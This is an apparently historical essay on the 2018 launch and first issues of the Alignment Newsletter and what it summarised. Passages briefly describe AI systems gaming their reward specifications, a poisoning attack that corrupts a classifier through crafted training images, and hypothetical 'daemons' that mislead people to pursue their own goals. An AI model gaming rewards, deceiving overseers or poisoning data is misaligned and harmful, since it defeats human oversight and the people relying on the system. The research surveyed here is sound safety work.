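# The launch of the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018 and its first issues

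## From emails to colleagues to a public newsletter

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, opened it to the public on April 9, 2018, after trying it out on his CHAI colleagues for a little under two months. It ran for years, and Shah's index page on the forum LessWrong, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), lists 173 numbered issues. Most of the evidence about his motives and thinking at the time comes from Shah himself, chiefly from his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019).

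### Alignment research in early 2018

To train a machine to do a job, people have to express what they want in a form that training can optimize, usually a reward, which is a number the system is trained to increase. The system can sometimes earn a high reward without doing what they wanted. In a case that OpenAI described in 2016, a program learning a boat-racing video game scored more by driving in circles and hitting the same bonus targets than by finishing the race. Alignment researchers worried about the same problem in far more capable systems, where people might not get the chance to notice the mistake and start again.

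Shah (2018) led *The Alignment Newsletter #3* with a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that draws on economics to compare alignment with writing contracts. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to have incentives that match the principal's own. In theory, a complete contract would achieve this by covering every circumstance that could arise, but nobody manages to write one. A designer has much the same problem when specifying a reward.

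CHAI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell had founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, worked largely on machines that learn what people want. CHAI's *News RSS feed* includes two examples from that spring and summer. In March 2018 Anca Dragan and Andrea Bajcsy, with two researchers from Rice University, published a paper on robots that learn from physical correction. When a person pushes the robot, it uses the push as evidence about what it should be doing, learning about one feature of the task at a time. In July Daniel Filan presented a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, or working out someone's goals from their behavior. Most of this counts as machine learning safety, in which researchers try to make systems that learn from data behave as intended, mostly by designing and testing algorithms.

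The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit also in Berkeley, was known for agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what ideal reasoning and decision-making would be for an artificial agent, however it is built. The research posts in MIRI's May 2017 newsletter included "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory" and "The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem". A logical inductor is an idealized procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted, and the first post concerns the difficulties of basing a decision theory on one. This kind of research relies on definitions and proofs rather than experiments.

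The two groups knew each other well. MIRI had run a machine learning workshop in April 2017, and shortly before Shah launched the newsletter, MIRI reported that Andrew Critch, who had been on leave from the institute to help set up CHAI, was joining CHAI as its first research scientist. But a person trained in one kind of research could easily have trouble following the other, and the two were published in different places. Machine learning papers went to conferences and to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. MIRI's people posted on a small site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published much of his thinking in blog posts.

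Alignment research also appeared on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, among posts on unrelated subjects. In nine days at the start of April 2018, the forum carried about fifty posts. One was Wei Dai's "Can corrigibility be learned safely?", on whether a system can safely learn to accept correction, which drew 115 comments. Another proved a result about logical inductors, and a third collected cases of AI systems gaming their specifications. Others included an essay on declining insect populations, an invitation to a Seder in New York and a role-playing game based on Harry Potter fan fiction. According to the retrospective, Shah found his own reading through newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for sifting new arXiv papers.

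### The digests that already existed

Several newsletters covered related topics. MIRI's monthly newsletter was the closest in subject. Its last issue before Shah's launch led with four of the institute's own write-ups and linked a piece from the forecasting project AI Impacts, an OpenAI paper on interpretable machine learning and two of Christiano's posts. Most of these items were listed by title only, so readers had to open "Robustness to Scale", for example, to find out whether it was worth reading. CHAI also had a newsletter, but since 2017 it had used it for news of the Center, its mission and its people.

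The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, had a far larger mailing list. Its organizers sent the *April 2018 EA Newsletter* (2018) to 51,653 subscribers four days after Shah's first public issue. Among the charity grants and job openings, its AI items were a podcast interview with a DeepMind researcher, a pair of private workshops and a survey for people considering careers in AI policy. It had almost nothing on technical alignment papers. The writer Gwern Branwen's monthly collection of links included plenty of research, but on whatever interested Gwern. The *May 2017 Gwern.net newsletter* (2017) covered human genetics, deep reinforcement learning and music.

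Shah later wished he had studied Import AI, a weekly newsletter about AI as a whole by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. It combined summaries with a good deal of Clark's own comment, and alignment was one of its many subjects. Clark's newsletter and Shah's were soon recommended together. In October 2018, Rosie Campbell wrote in *Ai Newsletters* (2018) that the most helpful newsletters come from individuals working in the field, and she listed her favorites, with Shah's first and Import AI second. Campbell was Shah's colleague at CHAI.

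A technical researcher could have subscribed to all of these and still had no dependable way of learning what the week's alignment papers contained.

### A suggestion at a seminar

Someone at a CHAI seminar, whom Shah does not name, first suggested that members take turns finding new research papers and sending them to the others. Shah was already finding papers for himself, keeping a database of readings in a Google Doc, and writing summaries for his own notes. He offered to do the whole job alone.

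He also expanded it to include short summaries and advice on who should read each paper and when, reasoning that these would save his colleagues more time than a list alone. This took little extra work because he already wanted to read and summarize a lot of papers. In a reply to a comment on the retrospective, he mentioned that he was still new to the field when he started the newsletter. That was unusual for someone advising other researchers on what to read, but it helps explain why he wanted to read so much.

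Counting back from the launch puts the first internal newsletter in mid-February 2018. When Shah announced the public version, he described the emails as weekly, each covering the previous week, but in the same post he counted only five for about two months of content. A weekly schedule would have produced seven or eight, so either he skipped some weeks or some emails covered more than one. They averaged about one every eleven days.

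At first Shah tried to summarize every link he found. By the fourth email he had realized that he could not, so he began including some links with a title and author but no summary or opinion. This kept the list broad while he summarized selectively, but readers could not tell whether he had judged an unsummarized paper minor or had run out of time. He also sorted the items into more categories, partly to break up what he called a "giant wall of text". Before the first public issue, he moved his database from the Google Doc to a spreadsheet, from which a script generated the email.

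There were only five internal emails, so the version with bare links can have gone out at most twice before strangers saw it. Shah wrote that the emails "pretty quickly proved to be valuable" but gave no figures. His readers were people he saw at seminars, who shared his vocabulary and much of his background. They could tell him whether the digest saved them time, but not whether an outsider would follow it or whether someone at MIRI would find the selection lopsided.

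### What it was for, and why he waited

Shah made the digest public for the same reason he started it, which was to save researchers time. If it saved time for one research group, it would save more for the whole field. A year later, he said the aim at launch had been to give technical AI safety researchers a list of the relevant readings published each week and help them decide whether to read them. A summary written for that purpose does not have to replace the paper, as long as it tells readers enough to decide.

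Shah hoped above all that researchers would learn more about work outside their own subfields. He knew that newcomers might use the newsletter to teach themselves, but did not expect much to come of that. In a notice on April 23, two weeks after the launch, CHAI said the newsletter was for "everyone involved in AI Safety", which would include people working on policy and strategy, who were not Shah's main audience.

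He could have launched the newsletter in February and improved it in public, as a lot of startup advice would recommend. He held back because he saw "people's willingness to try out new things" as a limited resource shared by everyone with a project. A poor newsletter would lose its readers and make them warier of the next person's idea. Startups can ignore this, he argued, because competition forces them to move fast, but someone starting a project in a small research community should plan more and use up less of other people's patience. Testing the format on colleagues let him make early mistakes without using up the wider community's willingness to try new things.

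For the same reason, Shah privately committed to keeping the newsletter going for at least six months, as long as most other people thought it valuable. The condition let him stop if nobody wanted a newsletter about alignment, which would at least have taught the next person something. He wanted to rule out stopping because he had got bored or had privately lost faith in something others still found useful. He thought that if two to five earlier newsletters had fizzled out, people would have expected his to do the same and would not have subscribed. He had never regarded the newsletter as a weekly obligation, so he did not count it as a mistake when he fell more than a week behind in early 2019. By then he had replaced the six-month commitment with a rolling three-month one.

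The reasoning is persuasive, but there is little evidence that it made any difference. Shah conceded in the 2019 retrospective that he could not point to any good outcome of the commitment, though he still thought it had been right to make it. After listing the things he believed he had done well before the launch, he added that the list made it look as if he had thought of them all at the start and they had all mattered, which was "almost certainly not the case". He was sure that he was rationalizing some of them with hindsight, and he supposed that he had forgotten other considerations that came to nothing. He described the trial in the announcement at the time, and CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) also describes the newsletter as "incubated at CHAI during 2018", but the retrospective is the only source for the talk of a shared resource and the six-month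 promise.

His one regret was that he had not looked closely at other newsletters, especially Import AI, before starting his own. He thought he might then have seen from the beginning how much readers value opinions and detailed summaries, instead of drifting toward both over a couple of months. He named no other real mistake, which he attributed mainly to getting little feedback. His two-month trial of sending emails to colleagues had shown him how many papers he could summarize, but he might have learned more about what readers wanted from a summary by spending an afternoon with back issues of Import AI.

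### April 9, 2018

Shah emailed the first public issue to himself and one test recipient. It appeared on LessWrong at 4:00 that afternoon, and the announcement followed at 9:16 that evening. In the short announcement, he explained that he had been writing these emails for CHAI and that they had been useful enough that he was now making them public. He soon added public versions of the five internal emails to the archive, so new subscribers could read back to February.

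By August, readers could follow the newsletter by email or RSS. Shah put the signup form and the feed at the top of the LessWrong index page, next to a link to the spreadsheet of all the summaries. He also posted the issues on LessWrong for people who preferred to read and comment there. Colleagues at CHAI still received an internal version, in which he could be blunter about papers than he was willing to be in public.

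## How an issue was put together

Shah built each issue from a spreadsheet of papers and posts. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he asked readers to think of him as "the guy who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and incidentally emails out a list of the week's changes.

His main source of academic papers was Arxiv Sanity. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he estimated that he could decide in about five minutes whether to include a paper or post. Finding them was less reliable because it depended on websites he did not control. By April 2019 Arxiv Sanity had more or less stopped working for him, for reasons he could not identify, and Twitter kept showing him controversial posts instead of papers. He thought he might have to stop trying to keep up with the newest work and summarize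 whatever academic papers interested him.

### The spreadsheet and the script

Every item in the spreadsheet had a category, and some also had a summary and an opinion. Shah wrote a script that turned the week's items into an email. It reported an error if he had given an opinion of an item but no summary. Even a very short summary would have passed this check. In issue #2, on April 16, 2018, he gave his opinion of an article about a Chinese startup after a summary that read only "See Import AI".

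Another check required the summary's writer to be entered as "Richard", "Dan H" or a blank, which meant Shah. Shah did every step alone in April 2018, and he must have added this check some months later, since Richard Ngo volunteered to write summaries in September 2018 and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterward. To make room for Ngo, Shah added a column to the spreadsheet and changed a few lines of code. By September 2019, CHAI reported, the newsletter had eight active summarizers, who could all choose to be paid, and Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher.

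He also used the spreadsheet for his own research a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of something he had read long before. He advised readers to search it whenever they found an interesting paper, and to read his summary before deciding whether to open the paper. He admitted that it suited him better than anyone else, because he had chosen the categories and read far more than a typical researcher. A year after the launch, the spreadsheet still contained nothing published before 2018.

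### Issue #3 from top to bottom

Issue #3 went out on April 23, 2018, two weeks after the launch, and had 21 items. The table counts each item once, under its subject.

| Part of the issue | Items | Summarized | With an opinion | Bare links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI alignment | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Near-term concerns | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI strategy and policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI capabilities | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
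| News | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The remaining item, a Google tool called Talk to Books, had no summary of its own. Shah sent readers to Import AI for it.

He opened with three highlights: the paper on contracts and alignment, a post about one of Paul Christiano's proposals, and the winners of a prize for alignment research. He listed each again under its category, with a note that he had already summarized it. Readers could therefore stop after the highlights, as Rosie Campbell suggested in *Ai Newsletters* for people short on time, or go straight to one subject without missing anything on it.

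The proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, trains a capable AI in stages. A person answers hard questions with help from copies of the current system, a new system learns to give the same answers, and the process repeats. The post, by forum user William_S, compares two kinds of overseer (the person or system that handles each small piece of a question). One could spend 15 minutes on its piece, but an input might manipulate it. The other would see only a sentence or two, so researchers could test it for such attacks, but it might never become very capable. Shah called the post excellent and warned that his summary had missed some of its important ideas, "so you should read it".

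The technical alignment part followed, divided by subfield. Under "Problems" Shah summarized Christiano's post on implicit extortion, in which an attacker makes no threats but harms you whenever you don't do what they want, until you learn to comply. Under "Reward learning" he summarized a paper by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues on shared autonomy, where a system sees a person's control inputs and learns to help. In a simulated moon landing, the person and the system together did better than either alone. He listed the other four items by title and author only, including the week's only item on agent foundations.

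The sections on near-term concerns and on AI strategy and policy each had a single link with no commentary, the first to a paper on attacks against medical image classifiers and the second to a congressional subcommittee's material on AI and public policy. The capabilities section came next and was the longest. It had papers on reinforcement learning, tables of what it costs to train common models, and two items on probabilistic programming, which lets programmers work with probability distributions in place of single numbers. Shah wrote that one of these two, an overview paper, seemed accessible, but that he was a poor judge of this because he used to do research in the area. The issue ended with a news section, whose only entry was the prize already mentioned earlier in the issue.

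Almost half the items were bare links. Shah eventually dropped them because nobody seemed to be clicking on them.

### Where the summary ended and the opinion began

Shah gave the contracts paper eight sentences of summary and two of opinion. In the summary, he explained why people cannot write complete contracts and designers cannot write complete rewards, mentioned that the paper draws several other ideas from research on contracts, and gave its main conclusion that AI systems will need a "common sense" understanding of what society will and will not sanction. Under the label "My opinion", he switched to the first person and wrote that he was excited to see such a strong connection to an existing field and especially liked Section 5, on common sense.

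*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes hiring someone to carry boxes across a room for a fixed payment per box. The contract does not mention vases. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it anyway, because she expects to suffer for breaking it, through a charge, a lost job, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot with the same deal would knock the vase over. The paper proposes that the robot should predict what the community around it would punish. It does not propose a fixed list of norms, because the right action changes with the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, for example, nobody cares about the vase.

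"Sanction" in the paper means punish, but a reader who had only Shah's summary could easily have taken it to mean approve. Shah also left out the paper's claim that learning a community's norms is a different research program from learning people's preferences, a pointed claim given how much of CHAI's own work was about preferences. His single sentence on the other ideas also covers a lot, including the finding that paying teachers by test scores can draw effort away from everything the tests don't measure, so a designer may do better to weaken or omit a reward that is easy to measure.

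None of this matters much to someone deciding whether to open the paper, because Shah told them what it was about and which section to turn to. The label also made clear that the enthusiasm was his. He did not mention that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield both listed CHAI as an affiliation, so public readers might not have known that he was recommending his colleagues' work.

In 2021 he explained that by then his summaries held things the authors would agree with, while his opinions held things he believed whether or not they did. He usually left claims he thought were wrong out of a summary unless they were central to the piece, so a later summary could reflect his judgment even if it contained no comment. He said his editorial policy had drifted over the years, so he may not have worked this way in April 2018.

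In issue #2, a week before the contracts paper, Shah used an opinion purely as reading advice. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defined an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned AI can still make mistakes. If it buys apples because it thinks you like them, but you prefer oranges, it is aligned but misinformed. Shah gave the definition, said that such an AI could misjudge when to interrupt people, and added that preventing catastrophic mistakes was important but less urgent. In his opinion, he called the post "short and readable" but said that anyone who had "nodded along with the summary" might not get much out of it.

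This was useful advice, but a reader who followed it would have missed Christiano's own doubts. He called his definition "extremely imprecise" and thought that "what H wants", where H is the person, was even harder to pin down than "trying". Shah also commented on the post, and when LessWrong users later chose the best posts of 2018, one of them nominated it primarily for his comment.

### The rule against strong criticism

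From the beginning, Shah avoided strongly criticizing particular pieces of research in the public newsletter. He gave three reasons in the retrospective. First, his criticisms were often too harsh or based on a misunderstanding, and he thought there was about a 90 percent chance that talking to the authors would improve his opinion of a paper he disliked. Second, so many people in the field read the newsletter that he worried about information cascades, and he wanted to present views he disagreed with as well as he could. Third, he did not want to alienate people, even when he was right.

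The 90 percent was a prediction, and he did not say how many such conversations it was based on. Two years later, Shah (2021) wrote in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* that his opinion of a paper he felt "meh" about almost always went up after he talked to the authors. This does not prove that his lower opinion was mistaken, since authors are good at defending their own work and a summarizer who has just met them has reasons to be kind.

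Shah admitted that the rule had two drawbacks. Holding back some of what he believed made him more likely to say something false or leave the wrong impression, which he considered a real loss. The rule also removed disagreement, one of the main ways a field makes progress, but this worried him less because he could disagree on the Alignment Forum, by email or in person. A commenter on the retrospective thought the rule sensible for a newsletter but said that, with no strong negative opinions to object to, he felt less urgency about writing in to correct anything.

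Shah kept his strong critiques for the internal version that went to CHAI. Outsiders cannot tell how much he left out of the public version, but they can check whether its early issues contain any strong critiques.

Shah expressed doubt or disagreement in three of the nine opinions in issue #3. He was unsure that anyone needed to solve implicit extortion, since an attacker would have to be very capable to go unnoticed. He was "somewhat surprised" that a method for learning an additional reward worked at all, because he could not see where the extra information came from. He asked readers to explain it, but nobody did in the comments on either forum.

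Shah's longest disagreement was with Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at Berkeley, who had argued that excitement over human-like intelligence was distracting people from more useful systems. Jordan wrote that success at imitating humans is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for those systems, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *We Call Them AI but That Confuses and Distracts Us*, and gave self-driving cars as an example. Shah asked why an AI with human intelligence could not do whatever human engineers would do to build such systems. He suggested one possible answer, that people might not know how to give the AI all the data humans have, and said he wished Jordan had engaged with the argument. The two may have been talking about different things, since Jordan was discussing the imitation of human abilities as a line of research and Shah was imagining that the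 research had fully succeeded. Shah agreed that the media overhyped the risks, and that people would build the useful systems Jordan wanted in the near future without human-like AI.

He had been blunter in issue #2, where he wrote that a post by Stuart Armstrong on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) felt to him "like a misunderstanding" of Christiano's version of the idea. In the same issue he found part of Wei Dai's analysis confusing and declined to comment on it.

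The rule did not stop Shah from disagreeing in public. He questioned particular claims, usually said how unsure he was, and did not tell readers that a piece of work was bad or a waste of their time. The early issues are consistent with his account of the rule, but a cautious newcomer to the field might have written much the same opinions without one.

### From choosing what to read to skipping it

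Over the following months Shah's summaries and opinions grew longer, though he did not know exactly why. At some point he began writing some summaries so that researchers could read them instead of the original. For papers, he often aimed to make the summary more useful than the abstract, introduction and conclusion combined.

He called the two kinds of summary "advertisements" and "explanations" in the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*. An advertisement gives the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also covers the key insights behind the results, with examples and definitions of jargon. Issue #3 already had both. His entry on the contracts paper was mostly an advertisement, but his three sentences on shared autonomy explained how the method worked as well as what it achieved.

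Shah made room for explanations by covering fewer papers. By 2021 he was choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and he warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He also thought it had become a worse overview of the field.

Shah had also come to think that opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued in the retrospective that many papers are written more to impress than to inform, and that even honest authors tend to overrate ideas they chose to work on, so a researcher who had no part in the work can give readers a better sense of how much it matters. He thought this also helped explain the success of Import AI and of ChinAI, a newsletter about AI in China, and he worried that nobody was giving such opinions on his own posts. Readers may have cared more about the summaries. In his 2021 survey,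 66 respondents rated his regular summaries 4.27 out of 5 on average and his opinions 3.95.

His reason for including opinions seems to conflict with his rule on criticism. If authors are too positive about their own work, readers most need an outsider's view when it is negative, but he shared his negative comments only with his colleagues at CHAI.

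## What the first issues covered

In the first public issue, Shah labeled his comments "Should you read it?", and most of them answered that question. He changed the label to "My opinion" a week later. By then he was also using the comments for other things. In issue #2, for example, he discussed at some length what voting theory means for AI without saying whether anyone should read the posts.

### Issue #1, April 9

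The first issue had 18 items. Shah led with Victoria Krakovna's list of AI systems that had followed their instructions literally without doing what the designer intended, much like the boat in OpenAI's racing game. Several examples were new to him, and he found them entertaining. He asked readers to send Krakovna more so that the field would have one standard list.

His second highlight was *My take on agent foundations* (2018), in which Alex Zhu explained what the research is for. Some concepts that matter for alignment are too vague to test, such as logical uncertainty, which is being unsure of mathematical facts that follow from what you know. If researchers can define such a concept exactly, they can check whether a machine learning system has the property they want. Zhu's example turns a loose question about "epistemic pits", or traps in reasoning, into whether a reasoning process meets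 the formal definition of a logical inductor. On this view, nobody is trying to build a safe AI from parts that agent foundations researchers design. Shah admitted that he did not know much about MIRI or its field, but the post made sense to him and he felt it had clarified things. One commenter found Zhu's recent posts insightful but his use of the word "metaphilosophy" confusing.

The other highlight was a report on a 2017 competition in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model get them wrong. Some teams built attacks and others built defenses. The best attacks and defenses did well on average, but each did badly against at least one opposing entry. Shah thought this was bleak for the defenders. An attacker who has enough computing power and can tell when a method has worked can try one after another, but a defender has to withstand all of them.

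Zhu wrote four of the ten items in the technical alignment part of the issue. In *Reframing misaligned AGI’s* (2018), he asked readers to imagine a well-meaning friend who misunderstands them, dismisses their objections and is far more powerful than they are. He expected something like this by default from a superintelligence that learned from human approval and kept improving itself. It would not be malicious, but the results might be just as bad. Shah liked the comparison but was not sure it accurately described the systems Christiano had in mind. He summarized another of Zhu's posts as one question, whether you would be comfortable making a single human a quadrillion times more powerful. He suggested that people's answers might show where optimistic and pessimistic safety researchers really differ.

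The longest summary in the issue was of *Poison Frogs!*, a paper by Ali Shafahi, W. Ronny Huang and colleagues on corrupting a model through its training data. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake a particular photograph of a plane for a frog. The attacker makes a new image that looks like a frog to people but that the network represents internally in almost the same way as the plane. People label the image a frog, so the attacker never has to change a label. When engineers retrain the network with this image included, the network learns to treat that internal representation as a frog and classifies the plane as a frog too. Shah was pleasantly surprised at how understandable the paper was.

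Shah also covered AI progress with no direct connection to safety. OpenAI had announced a contest on old Sega video games, in which a program could practice on some levels for as long as its designers liked but had only about 18 hours of play to learn a new one. People did well after two hours of practice and one hour on the new level. He expected researchers to adopt the games as a benchmark. He mentioned uses for safety when he saw them. For example, he thought a new kind of network that learns to plan might help researchers model humans.

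### Issue #2, April 16

OpenAI had just published a charter setting out the principles it meant to follow, and Shah put it first. He was "very excited" by it because he took it as a sign that the important developers might cooperate instead of racing one another. He picked out OpenAI's promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) before OpenAI did. Shah did not mention that OpenAI would presumably judge whether a rival fit that description, which leaves it a good deal of room.

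Shah's next highlight was a post by Matthew Rahtz, who had tried to reproduce a published result in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Shah found the lessons hard to summarize, so he listed a few instead. He thought people who did this research regularly would get little from the post beyond some useful software tricks. He wrote that everyone else should read it to learn what the work is like and to be able to talk to the people who do it, which was very close to what he hoped the whole newsletter would do.

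The third was a pair of posts on voting theory by Jameson Quinn. Voting theorists study how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and they have proved that no method can have every property people want. In a well-known example, one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority would prefer a different one. An AI that had learned all three people's preferences perfectly would face the same problem.

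Shah thought nobody would have to solve the problem now if people built an AI that at first copied how humans settle such things and later worked out its own theory of voting. But he saw that anyone whose system learns a reward from people has to decide how to combine what different people want. He thought Quinn's problems would carry over to AI better than the solutions, which voting theorists had designed for things like presidential elections.

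Much of the issue's alignment section concerned corrigibility and Christiano's plan for training AI in stages, iterated distillation and amplification. The plan depends on breaking a hard question into pieces too small to contain an attack on whoever answers them. Wei Dai saw a dilemma in this. Someone who answers each piece without its context will take people very literally and lack common sense, and a system built that way could end up resisting correction. The system might instead learn to accept correction by watching people interact, but it would have to take in those observations in pieces too, which could contain an attack if they were large and would make the system literal-minded again if they were small.

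Shah agreed that breaking up tasks would greatly reduce capability, and he wanted more people to work on the question, though he could not follow the part about attacks. A week later he highlighted William_S's post on two kinds of overseer, which deals with much the same trade-off, and wrote that it had improved his understanding of Christiano's agenda.

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection. In his example, a billionaire asks an AI to help him decide which charities to support. Depending on the AI's answer, he might come to care about effective altruism, charities' administrative costs, or animals, all of which are compatible with his current values. It is hard to say which answer leaves him in control. Armstrong concluded that the AI would have to work out what the billionaire values and help him pursue it. This requires learning human values, the hard problem that corrigibility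 was supposed to avoid.

This post struck Shah as a misunderstanding. Armstrong was judging the AI by what happens to the billionaire, whereas Shah thought Christiano's idea was also about what the AI is trying to do. A well-motivated adviser can still influence the person they advise. That answers Armstrong if the question is whether the AI is corrigible, but it leaves open which charities the AI should mention first.

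In another post, Christiano proposed that alignment research should at least guarantee that a system behaves well on average and acceptably in the worst case. Shah liked this way of dividing the problem and hoped researchers could use it for other kinds of AI.

He was most enthusiastic about a paper by Abhinav Verma and colleagues on programs that drive a simulated racing car. A neural network trained to drive consists of numbers that nobody can read, so Verma's group wanted the driver to be a short computer program instead. They defined a space of possible programs and searched it for one that earned a high reward. Because a blind search would be slow, they first trained a neural network to drive and then looked for the program whose outputs came closest to the network's.

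The program drove almost as well as the network on the track it had learned, and much better on a track it had never seen. Shah thought this was perhaps the most important result. A short program can't encode the quirks of one track, so it has to capture something more general. People can also read it and prove things about its behavior with methods that fail on large neural networks. Shah warned that he was biased, since he had thought about the area a lot and already expected AI to need something like programs to generalize well. He called the result only "some evidence" for this view, and one racing game is not much evidence for such a broad claim.

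### Issue #6, May 14

Issues #4 and #5 followed on schedule, on April 30 and May 7. *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018) had only eight items, and the Alignment Forum rated it a two-minute read, compared with seven minutes for issue #3.

The single highlight was about debate, a proposal that OpenAI had published on May 2. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that the judge can spot the better argument even when the question is too hard for the judge to answer alone. In OpenAI's first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time without a debate, and 88.9 percent when two competing agents chose which pixels to show it. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

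Shah highlighted a post by the forum user Vaniver, who had played several rounds of a debate game on OpenAI's website. Vaniver came away more optimistic about debate but worried that it might work only because the examples were so simple. Shah, who had not played the game, had found it hard to see how a debate picks out one path through a tree of possible arguments, where every claim could be challenged in several ways. He thought concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped.

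The only other alignment item with a summary was an open question from Christiano about "daemons". When engineers train an AI for one purpose, part of it might develop into a daemon, an agent with a different goal. Pursuing that goal could help with the task at first, but if the daemon gained enough influence, it could turn the whole system toward its own ends, even if the engineers had specified the right reward.

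Christiano suspected that choosing the fastest program for a task would prevent this. A daemon that aims to cause harm has to use computation to decide whether to do the task honestly or mislead people. Removing that computation would leave a faster program that still does the task. He made the idea precise by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logical operations) that solves a problem can ever contain a daemon.

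Shah was unsure what to think about daemons, which seemed unlikely to him in the neural networks of 2018 but possible in larger ones. He added that most alignment research would not help, because it aimed to give a system the right training signal, and a daemon can arise from the training process even when the signal is right. He put this under "Miscellaneous", near the end of the alignment section. According to Shah's index page, the subject was the lead item by issue #58, under the name mesa optimization.

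### Agent foundations beside machine learning

The table counts the items in issues #1, #2, #3 and #6. In each cell, the first number is how many Shah summarized and the second is how many he linked without a summary. It leaves out six items for which he sent readers to Import AI.

| Area | #1 | #2 | #3 | #6 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 5 |
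| Other technical alignment | 4 / 3 | 6 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 16 / 10 |
| Near-term concerns | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
| AI strategy and policy | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| AI capabilities | 2 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 6 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 9 / 9 |
| News | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Total | 10 / 6 | 9 / 9 | 11 / 9 | 3 / 5 | 33 / 29 |

Shah filed seven items under agent foundations and summarized two, both in the first issue. (Zhu's post explaining the field was under a different heading, for research agendas.) In one of the summarized items, people at MIRI scored their predictions of how much they would produce in 2017 and made new ones for 2018. Shah said he didn't know enough about MIRI to have any idea what the predictions meant, but he recommended them to readers who knew its agenda.

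The other was Alex Appel's "Musings on Exploration". In some theories, an agent judges an action by what it should expect given that it takes that action. If the agent is already certain that it won't take the action, the calculation divides by a probability of zero, and the agent can end up believing almost anything about what would have happened. A common remedy is to have the agent explore, trying each action now and then so that no probability is zero. Appel argued that some actions, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, are too dangerous to try even once, and that because exploring usually leaves the agent worse off, a capable agent has a reason to rewrite itself to stop exploring.

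This is a clear account of the difficulty, but under "Should you read it?" Shah answered that he couldn't really say, because he didn't know enough to understand what was going on in the post. He summarized nothing else under that heading in these issues. The items he linked without a summary included "Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles" and "No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor". The second title states its result, that a reasoner whose probabilities never change cannot be a logical inductor, but only someone who already knew the field would learn much from either title.

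Shah did not summarize machine learning research on safety much more often than agent foundations. The technical alignment and near-term sections included ten machine learning papers, and he summarized four of them: the adversarial competition, the poisoning attack, the racing programs and the paper on shared autonomy in issue #3. One more summary under agent foundations would have put that field slightly ahead. He summarized 14 of the 21 other items in those two sections, a higher share than in either field. These were largely essays, such as Christiano's, Zhu's and Quinn's, which take less work to summarize than a proof or an experiment.

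Shah's comments show the difference better than the counts. He could explain why a machine learning result was bleak for defenders or why a method surprised him, but he kept telling readers that he was out of his depth on agent foundations. He also wrote nine summaries of general AI capabilities research, mostly machine learning, so a reader from MIRI could learn a good deal about that field. A machine learning researcher would have learned what agent foundations was for, but very little of what its researchers had found that week.

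A year later he more or less agreed. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he wrote that he tried to make his explanations accessible both to people in traditional AI and to people at MIRI. He also said that he often left out good agent foundations work because he found it hard to understand, and that this was one reason his spreadsheet was not a comprehensive database of the field. When a reader asked for a yearly overview, he suggested starting from someone else's annual review of alignment research, partly because it might include an agent foundations paper he had not summarized.

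Shah's own explanation fits the early issues better than disagreement does, though disagreement could have played a part too. In those issues he sounds unfamiliar with agent foundations rather than hostile to it, and his first public issue highlighted a post defending it. But the retrospective also mentions his "general opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety", and Eliezer Yudkowsky was a founder of MIRI.

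There is no record that Shah decided to cover both fields. In the announcement he promised only the week's content "relevant to AI alignment", and in the retrospective he described his intended readers but didn't say when or why he chose them. His categories ranged widely. Agent foundations had its own heading in each of the first three issues, and issue #2 also had headings for reward learning theory and interpretability. He may simply have collected everything that people in the field called alignment research and summarized what he could.

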